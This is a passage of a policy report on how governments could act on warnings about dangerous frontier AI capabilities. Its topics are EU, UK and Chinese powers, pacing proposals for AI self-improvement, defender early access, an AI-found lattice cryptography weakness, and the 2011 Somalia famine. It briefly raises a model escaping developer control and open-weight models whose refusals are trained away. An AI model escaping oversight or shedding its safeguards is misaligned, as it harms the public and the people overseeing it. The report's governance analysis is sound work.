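
The European Union has the strongest written powers of the four. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. OpenAI warned about Astra five days after those powers took effect.

Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission can then require the developer to hand over documents. If these documents don't settle the matter, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access through the model's programming interface or even its source code. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

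Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before imposing a requirement, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make its promises legally binding. A developer that refuses access or ignores a requirement risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to notify the Commission of a model.

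It is much less clear whether the Commission can do any of this before a model is on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes. The wording of Article 93 also fits products already on sale, since a company cannot recall a model that no customer has.

The Commission arguably does have some power over a model that is still being trained. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. On that reading, the Commission could at least question a company such as OpenAI, which already sells other models in Europe, about one it is still training. A binding order to stop the training would be a much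 bigger step, and the developer could cite the exemption to challenge it in court.

In practice, the Commission can prepare early but probably can't give an order until the release. In Astra's case, it could have read the August 7 warning, asked OpenAI for its test results, and had a decision ready for the day European customers got access. It would have had to finish an evaluation in 27 days with powers it had never used. A developer could also avoid the Commission by keeping a model out of Europe. European hospitals would then get no protection from an attacker who used the model elsewhere.

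### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the best-resourced testing bodies in the world, but it has almost no authority to act on what it finds. It is part of a government department and is not a regulator, and the UK has no law specifically for frontier models. If a developer ignored its findings, the institute could publish them or take them to ministers.

In extreme cases, British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can do so if an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations can prohibit activities, but they expire after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. A model that was about to let criminals shut down power stations might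 meet the conditions, but a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability probably would not. Even if the conditions were met, British regulations could not stop training in California.

China's main instrument is a set of rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have a service suspended for serious violations. Unlike the other three, China therefore has a routine point before public launch at which an official can say no. But the assessments have mostly concerned a model's output, particularly on politics, rather than its ability to break into a hardened browser. The rules also exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. In practice,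 the Chinese state has so many other ways to pressure a company that its lack of a written power over training may not matter much.

### Telling other governments

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps toward a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei called it a hotline and applauded it. Trump said on September 29 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, so the channel is not a sign that shared rules will follow.

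A hotline can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's systems during a test, investigators in Beijing might take the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick message naming the company and explaining the test could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. But a hotline can't make either country delay a model or even answer the call. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

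An incident channel also starts too late for a capability warning. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. Each side then knew about a launch before its radar operators had to interpret it. An equivalent for AI might be notice that a developer is about to run a large test of a model's cyberattack ability with internet access.

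Governments would be much more reluctant to share a finding like the one about Astra. Sharing it would give a rival evidence that the ability is within reach, and might make the model a target for theft. Two governments could reduce these risks by exchanging only advice for defenders, such as which kinds of software to update first, but they would have to trust each other enough to follow the advice.

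### The proposals of autumn 2026

Many people inside the companies thought existing powers were inadequate. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan at the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, similarly thought the government should take steps now that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

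#### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei's essay of November 30 is the most detailed of the autumn's proposals. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a federal law that covers only frontier companies. Companies would assess a model's risks each time they began training or internal use, as well as at release. Government agencies, or outside groups they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The power to block internal use would have applied to Astra on August 7, when OpenAI was already using it.

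Anthropic had asked for less in June. According to Quartz (2026), the company's legislative proposal would have required developers to test their models, publish summaries, hire at least one independent evaluator and protect their weights, with fines that rose with worldwide revenue and repeated violations. A company can decide that a release is worth the fine, but it can't pay to avoid complying with an order.

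Amodei considered slowing frontier AI development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking any model that passes a capability threshold unless its safeguards have improved to match. He prefers blocking because, Johnson reports, it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. A careful company would get to release before a careless one, whereas a limit on computing power would hold both back equally.

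The threshold is hard to set. Amodei proposed no values and suggested leaving them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, which would need a new law to take on the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had already identified this weakness in an earlier federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. The draft relied on certified assessors and on ways of measuring loss of control and AI self-improvement, none of which yet existed. The institute expected these to take years to build. Its greatest worry was that Congress could displace state laws before the federal system was ready, leaving a period with no working law at either level.

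Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal law. Diario TI notes that this contrasts with a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October and would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that Anthropic lobbied for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei wrote in his essays. Publishing an essay costs less than lobbying, so lawmakers would do well to compare the essay with any text Anthropic's lobbyists bring them.

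Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the plan but doubted that the tests and audits would constrain developers. The large developers already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing would change little. He also thought that a company could write an empty risk report if it was determined to. A power to block answers part of this objection, but only if the agency is willing to use it against a company whose products the government depends on.

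#### The waiting period

The newest part of the plan would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier model. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days. Amodei is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He does not think today's models can do this but expects that models may be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

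He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a little arithmetic shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose that research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and that the company must wait W days before using it. During the wait, it does W days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have finished in W/r days. The next model is therefore late by:

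delay = W × (1 − 1/r)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule causes little delay while models help only modestly with research, but the delay approaches the full wait as they take over the work. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier allows a rough calculation of the current delay. If AI assistance explained all of that gain, and three generations of models had contributed equally, each would have sped up research by about 26%. A 90-day wait would then delay the next model by less than three weeks. This calculation is for a company limited only by research speed. The delay would be shorter if the company were also waiting for chips or data centers.

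In the same result, a company with a tenfold speed-up would still build a new model every 111 days under a 90-day wait, or more than three a year, compared with one every 30 days without the wait. The wait gives people time to study each model but doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

Enforcement depends on the exemption for safety work. Improving a model's ability to find flaws in its own code could count as safety research or as capability research, and Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's voluntary rule the company itself decides which. A regulator would need records of which model worked on which project, and staff able to judge what the projects were for. It would have real cases to decide, because OpenAI had by then rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in self-improvement.

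#### OpenAI's common limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the limits as flexible. The companies would agree on the standards, and Diario TI reports that the plan gives government no specific role.

OpenAI also proposed perplexity as a common measure of capability, and Amodei welcomed this as a step forward. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words (strictly, pieces of words) that actually come next in a passage, then:

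perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a developer can measure it during pretraining, long before anyone connects the model to tools. A limit based on perplexity could therefore apply earlier than one based on attacks against a browser.

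But perplexity is only loosely related to danger. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, which can leave its prediction of ordinary text unchanged or make it worse. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one could run an attack by itself. For their scores to be comparable, companies would also have to use the same passages, split text into pieces the same way, and keep the passages out of the training data.

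Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical equipment. Nobody has tried to use it for an agreement to build something more slowly, and a court might not accept that use.

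Even a lawful agreement would not bind a company that declined to sign or later withdrew. Amodei's plan is stronger on this point, which matters because he thinks one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. The advantage of OpenAI's plan is that the companies could begin without Congress. The two plans might reasonably be combined, with the shared measure first and a law to enforce it later.

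### Sacks's objection and the replies

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is the best-known opponent of giving the government these powers. He makes several arguments, some stronger than others.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September that a company worried about its models can slow down today without Washington's permission. Anthropic's delays show that a single company can do this. But one company's delays don't slow its rivals, and slowing them would be the main purpose of a law.

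Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, noted that Europe's strict liability rules were due to start on December 9. Liability may well make companies more careful. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, doubted that it was enough for catastrophes, although he generally fears overregulation. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few companies could pay that. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to avoid causing greater losses. Courts also act after the harm, so liability gives officials no way to act when a warning arrives.

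In August, Sacks attacked the idea of an industry-funded body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line while China caught up, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a sympathetic account on a political website. Delay is a risk with an agency as small as CAISSI. Lawmakers could limit it by copying American merger law, under which companies notify the government of a large deal and may generally complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. A deadline would prevent open-ended delays, but a dangerous model could be released because the agency was too busy to examine it.

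In an essay written in the spring, Ball took an interview to mean that Sacks accepted the need for some kind of staggered release for models with new and dangerous abilities, such as Mythos, rather than releasing them to the public as soon as they were ready. If Ball is right, Sacks and Amodei disagree less about whether a company should sometimes delay a release than about whether an official should be able to force it to.

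Sacks's argument about fixed costs deserves the most attention. On November 30, he criticized a proposed rule that would apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so the rule would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but only 0.04% at one with $50 billion.

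The usual reply is to exempt small companies, and Amodei says his law would apply only at the frontier. That works if the cutoff rises as computing gets cheaper. A cutoff set at a fixed number of calculations will cover more companies every year, including many whose models are far behind. A cutoff based on what a model can do would avoid this, but a small company would then have to pay for tests to learn whether the law applied to it. A fair compromise would be a cheap screening test, followed by expensive tests only if the model does well.

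The argument is weaker against a waiting period. Waiting doesn't require a large legal department, and under Amodei's version, a company that has just built a much more capable model must wait. If anything, this helps competitors that are behind, and some of them may come to support a waiting period for that reason.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The GPT-5.6 request partly supports his concern, because White House offices were approving customers without published criteria. But the request was made without any statute, so leaving the law unchanged would not stop officials from intervening. A law could require written reasons, time limits and a quick appeal to a judge,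 none of which OpenAI's customers had in June.

### Jobs that no agency has

It is often unclear who in the US would use these powers, as the Federation of American Scientists and the 2024 disclosure proposal both found. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called in June for a dedicated government function to track the cyber abilities of frontier models, and conceded that plans for withstanding a loss of control were less developed than those for other dangers.

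| Job | Closest existing body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has crossed a threshold | CAISSI | Legal authority, and access that a developer can't refuse |
| Order a delay or a halt | White House offices | A statute |
| License outside testers | California's planned registry of auditors | A federal licensing body and agreed tests |
| Pass a warning to defenders | CISA, for cyber threats | Responsibility for findings about AI models |
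| Lead the response to a model acting without human control | None | An agency, and a plan for it to follow |
| Receive a warning from another country | The channel with China, for incidents | An office for capability warnings |

Congress would have to close some of these gaps. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that regulating AI would be a priority for a Democratic majority, and his party won a majority in November. A bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who opposes tighter rules. Trump could close the other gaps himself. For example, he could name CISA as the office that passes warnings to defenders, or choose an agency to lead if a model escapes its developer's control. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend both steps in its report.

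For now, the decisions would fall to whoever happened to be involved. A developer in the position OpenAI was in when it reached its conclusion about Astra could call the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, CAISSI or Clayton's task force. Any of them could ask the developer to wait, but none could order it to.

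## Preparing defenders before a capability spreads

A developer that agrees to wait controls only its own model. Competitors with similar chips and methods will probably reach the same ability some months later, and some of them publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads these weights can train away the model's refusals and run it where nobody monitors it, and the developer can't recall it. Holding back one model therefore gives defenders a limited time to protect whatever the ability threatens.

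AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated in February, the gap in ability is:

share of frontier ability = 2^(−lag / 4.7)

A model four months behind would have about 55% of the leaders' ability, and a model seven months behind about 36%. If the lag is measured between release dates, an open-weight model with Astra's cyber ability could appear between early January and early April 2027. These dates are rough, and an open-weight model might match Astra on most test tasks but still lack the ability that most worries a browser maker, which is breaking out of a hardened browser.

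Competitors can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On September 8, three US agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to the National Security Agency's *News & Highlights* page. A restricted release makes distillation harder, because competitors need access to a model to collect its answers, but it doesn't stop them from developing the ability independently.

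Open-weight developers may hold some models back too. In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights, set conditions under which it would withhold a model from download. Withholding models could give defenders more time, but only if other open-weight developers did the same, since an attacker needs just one capable model. It would also hurt defenders who rely on open models, as Hugging Face did against the July attack.

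### Early access for defenders

Developers have tried to use this time by giving defenders a model first. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, the cyber model it was holding back from general release, to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Mythos was still limited to vetted organizations in June.

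These partners were a sensible first choice, because a repair to Linux or a major browser also protects users outside the program. Hospitals and small utilities mostly run other people's software and can't change its code, so they would have gained less from the model. But they also have their own settings and custom software, which their suppliers don't check.

OpenAI also gave selected defenders Astra's full cyber abilities before the wider access it planned through its Daybreak Blue program. Because it declined to name the infrastructure organizations in the first group, a water company can't find out whether the maker of its control software has had a chance to look for flaws. A company may also not realize it needs access until it is under attack, as happened to Hugging Face. Any program that takes days to vet applicants should therefore let them apply before they need access.

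Academic researchers have also asked for access. On November 20, Chris Peikert, a cryptographer who is chief scientific officer at the blockchain company Algorand, called on AI companies to give academics access to their most capable models, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). He also wanted the companies to report failed attacks. These reports would help defenders by showing which systems withstood a serious attempt.

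#### Whether repair kept up

In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and that more than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. The figure shows how quickly a model can create a backlog. Most maintainers hadn't yet had time to respond, so it doesn't measure how many flaws they eventually fixed.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. Later that month, it fixed 271 flaws found by the model in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla has its own security staff, controls its own code and can update most users' browsers automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software in the evenings receives the same kind of report but has none of these advantages.

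Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then in more danger. Giving maintainers a powerful model therefore helps most if the model writes and tests fixes as well as finding flaws, and if customers install the fixes quickly.

Flaws are easiest to fix before a product is in use. In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering for wide use. The Block reports that HAWK's designers later withdrew it. HAWK was still a candidate, so nobody had to replace it in banks or phones.

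### The lattice cryptography disclosure

In November 2026, unreleased Claude models found a weakness in a kind of encryption that governments had already adopted as a standard. Most of the internet relies on older methods such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one, but experts have generally assumed that one may be available in five to ten years, according to Segal's *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Council on Foreign Relations). NIST has therefore chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The two relevant here, both of which use lattices, are ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys for encrypted communication, and ML-DSA, which creates digital signatures.

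A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography protects information using problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. This is easy for someone with a secret description of the grid and extremely hard for anyone else.

#### What the models found

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which are built from repeating algebraic patterns. The patterns make the methods fast and keep the keys small, but they also give attackers something to exploit. Anthropic's new attack exploits them with a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes how its cost grows. The formula uses n for the size of each structured component, and c for a number that depends on how many components there are. Leaving out less important factors, the cost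 is about:

n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by 27%, whereas under earlier attacks it would have roughly doubled. Enlarging the components of these lattices would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

At the sizes in use, the new attack is much slower than the old ones. The group estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Those versions are meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, which an attacker could find with at most 2^128 guesses. The exponent would have to fall roughly eightfold for the new attack to reach that range. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n fixed at 256 and add components to increase security, so the formula's main gain, which comes from a growing n, doesn't apply to them directly.

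NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and concluded that the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The review group's figure was a number of operations, which one machine can perform one after another. The attack is impractical either way, but the number of operations does not directly determine the size of the machine.

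Anthropic reported no better attack on either kind of lattice using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its three other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but may offer attackers fewer openings. The finding still raises some doubt about structured lattices. The review group expects the attack to improve soon, and Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, told The Block that history points to "large constants melting". The group also mentioned another recent attack on structured lattices, which runs on ordinary computers and builds on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Models from two companies had weakened the theory behind the same kind of encryption within a short time.

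#### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published the papers on November 30, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, published its assessment the same day. Several members had two weeks to study the drafts, and they used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost.

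The group advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards, because breaking the older methods would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It suggested choosing the highest security level that each use allows, and combining methods based on different mathematics so that one failure doesn't expose the data. It also wanted systems that let operators replace an encryption method quickly, and more standards to choose from. NIST had already picked HQC, a backup based on different mathematics.

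This was much better than the notice defenders got about Astra. Named outside experts checked the finding before publication, and readers got their opinion and practical advice along with the evidence. But the group was not fully independent, because Anthropic had chosen who saw the drafts and the group relied on Anthropic to say which attacks had failed.

#### The weekend of alarm

The handling of the news was much worse than the handling of the research.

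| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 16 | Anthropic shares the drafts |
| November 27 | Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that will not endanger deployed systems |
| November 28 | The Guardian reports talk of important cryptography findings at AI companies |
| November 29 | An Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, links to the review group's website, which lists a "forthcoming" statement |
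| November 30, morning | Germany's cybersecurity agency says it is reviewing claims that someone has broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA |
| November 30, evening | Anthropic publishes the papers, and the review group its assessment |

By midday on November 29, Weis's post had more than 1.9 million views. He wrote that the panel was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to announce anything, but readers still couldn't tell from this whether their data was safe. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said he had heard rumors that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Anthropic's finding had nothing to do with RSA. So the German agency's experts were examining an unsupported claim just after the agency had raised its threat assessment to "tense to critical".

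Aaronson had said that deployed systems were safe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said on November 28 that it had seen no specific information about a practical threat. But neither could speak for Anthropic. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked afterwards why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people about cryptocurrencies.

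His criticism is fair. By November 28 at the latest, Anthropic could have said that its finding concerned post-quantum methods and threatened no system in use. An attacker would have learned almost nothing, since nobody has a computer that could run the attack. The review group could also have introduced itself before it had a finding to discuss, so that people would not take the launch of its website as news of a disaster.

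But if a company denies every false rumor, people will take its silence about a later one as confirmation. A developer that finds a usable attack on RSA will need time to arrange repairs in private, and it won't be able to reassure people as it could if the rumor were false. It could instead announce a fixed policy of not commenting on findings under review, and give a date for its next statement. People would still be anxious, but they could infer less from its silence.

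#### Notice to Congress

A few hours before the papers came out, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing. They wanted to hear from Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and the office of the director of national intelligence, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. They asked whether advanced models might break encryption and what federal agencies would need in order to protect their networks.

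By then, the executive branch had held the drafts for two weeks. Judging by their request, these two lawmakers did not know what the executive branch knew, although Congress decides how much agencies can spend on replacing encryption. Bill Wright, of the data-storage company Everpure, thought the government needed a formal process for evaluating and disclosing such weaknesses. The coordinator that researchers proposed in 2024 could do this work if its rules also covered when to tell Congress.

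#### The second warning

The lattice finding was an unusually easy case. The attack needs a machine that doesn't exist, so Anthropic could publish everything and let outsiders check it. The standards had been public for years, and many cryptographers could judge an attack on them. Organizations were already replacing older encryption, so defenders mainly had to carry on with their plans.

Two days later, a second warning showed how much harder it is to advise people without showing them the evidence. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American companies had disclosed AI discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they did not see an immediate and widespread threat. In a separate statement the same day, the NSA said that the discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers together presented a "significant threat".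 Reuters reported in *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'* that it could not reconcile the two statements. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but the agencies should have explained that in one statement.

It was not clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA referred to several companies and left its advice on lattice standards unchanged. The agency told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove unapproved methods, including some that protect ordinary websites, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The joint statement gave financial companies no timetable and no details of the affected cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, so a bank could tell that it should hurry but not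 what to replace first.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, then backed the government's advice. Their two-sentence statement, published in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, doesn't mention any discovery. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," in a post quoted by ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). He added that he could not yet share all the details.

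Press reports soon gave a possible explanation for the NSA's warning. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted it. Two people familiar with the findings said the results did not compromise RSA-2048. According to the New York Times, the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's models on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed the request.

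A pause would reduce the chance of a leak, but it would also stop the companies from finding weaknesses that defenders need to know about, while other developers might keep looking. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, thinks AI companies must test cryptography because it is better to find a weakness before an adversary does. Keeping the work in a small team could be a reasonable compromise for attacks that someone could use now, but it would be a poor rule for theoretical results like the lattice papers, which became more useful to defenders once outside cryptographers could examine them.

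#### How fast encryption can change

The second warning brought one firm commitment from outside the AI developers. Faisal reports that Cloudflare promised to move all its products and internal systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2027. If Cloudflare does so sooner than it would have without the briefing, it will have responded to the warning, and the move will protect many small businesses that rely on the company.

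Most organizations will take longer. According to MeriTalk, the US government's deadlines are the end of 2030 for new methods of setting up keys on its most important systems, the end of 2031 for digital signatures on those systems, and 2035 for everything else. NIST must also validate encryption products before suppliers can sell them to federal agencies. A NIST official told Johnson that clearing the backlog of products awaiting validation was the fastest way to help.

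Cloud companies can upgrade many of their customers at once, but Segal expects small firms that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle. These firms may first have to find out where they use encryption, because applications and devices often come with their own. An organization that keeps an up-to-date list of the encryption it uses, and buys products that let it change methods, will be able to act on a warning about any method. It can make these preparations without knowing what the AI companies have found.

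### Biological defenses

Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers in a day at almost no cost per copy. Nothing comparable can protect people who have no immunity to a new disease. Most of the defenses OpenAI named in its June 2025 biology warning require laboratories, factories or new laws.

DNA suppliers can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. One supplier could add screening in weeks or months, but an attacker can look for another that hasn't. Screening therefore depends on nearly every supplier taking part, including foreign ones, which usually requires legislation. OpenAI's post referred to an executive order, issued the month before, that gave US officials 90 days to revise the government's screening rules, but they missed the deadline.

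Disease surveillance means looking for unusual infections in hospital patients or traces of new pathogens in sewage. Health agencies need sampling sites, sequencing machines and trained staff, and they have to run the system long enough to learn what normal results look like. A government that started after a warning might have equipment within months but would take longer to trust the readings.

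Medical supplies take even longer to produce. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British patients began receiving a fully tested vaccine that December. Those eleven months were extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but open-weight models trail the leading models in cyberattack capability by only four to seven months. The lag in biology may be different, and someone with a capable model would still need materials and laboratory skill. But a country that waited to prepare until such a model had spread could easily be too late.

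Biological defenses such as protective masks and sewage monitoring work against many pathogens, whereas a browser maker needs to know which flaw to repair. Governments could therefore have started preparing these defenses after a warning as vague as OpenAI's in 2025. But it is difficult to keep funding them year after year when no attack occurs.

#### After the July 2025 summit

OpenAI planned to use the biodefense summit to discuss how its models could speed up work on treatments and other countermeasures, and to strengthen its partnerships with the US and allied governments. There is little public evidence that the summit led to stronger defenses.

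OpenAI's August 2026 account of what it had done since the warning mentioned no new surveillance program or agreement with DNA suppliers. The participants may have made private arrangements, but a hospital can't base its plans on arrangements it doesn't know about.

Before the summit, OpenAI wrote that protection against biological threats would create opportunities for founders and investors, and in the autumn of 2025 it invested in two biodefense start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio. Valthos builds software for detecting biological threats and updating treatments, and Red Queen Bio works on defenses against pathogens that people might design with AI. It is unclear whether the summit influenced either investment. Both companies could become useful, but someone would still have to test any treatment that software proposes and manufacture millions of doses.

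The most relevant later step was the AI executives' June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. It came eleven months after OpenAI released its first model rated "High" in biology. Even if Congress had agreed immediately, regulators would have had to write the detailed rules, and suppliers would have had to install and test the screening.

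## How long a response takes, and how to prepare it in advance

Famine forecasters, nuclear regulators and health agencies have issued warnings for decades. Their records show what can delay a response even when a warning is accurate and reaches the right people.

### Famine in Somalia, 2011

In August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a forecasting service funded by the US government, predicted poor rains. It later forecast that herders in south and central Somalia were likely to become "extremely food insecure" (quoted in Center for Global Development, *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy*, 2011). In March 2011 it warned of famine (FEWS NET, *When early warning is not enough*, 2012). In the eleven months before the UN declared a famine, FEWS NET and a partner unit published 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors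 (Bailey, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, 2012).

The UN declared a famine in Somalia on July 20, 2011. By then, that year's appeal for Somalia had raised $309 million. A month later it had raised $625 million, so donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the seven months before it. The famine killed about 258,000 people, according to *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013).

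Bailey interviewed 30 people at donors, aid agencies and forecasting services to find out why the money came so late. Officials would be easy to blame if they paid for a crisis that never arrived, but if they waited, they shared the blame with every other donor. One interviewee said asking officials for early money meant asking them to "put their jobs on the line". Agency staff often passed warnings on by email to managers who might get more than a hundred messages a day. Some agencies had no clear decision-maker and kept no record of whether anyone had made a decision.

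Politics made things worse. Al Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled the worst-hit areas, and aid workers risked prosecution in the US if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011. The World Food Programme, the UN's main food agency, had pulled out in January 2010, and nobody planned how to replace it. The agencies did not ask for more money as the warnings grew more urgent, because they thought donors would refuse.

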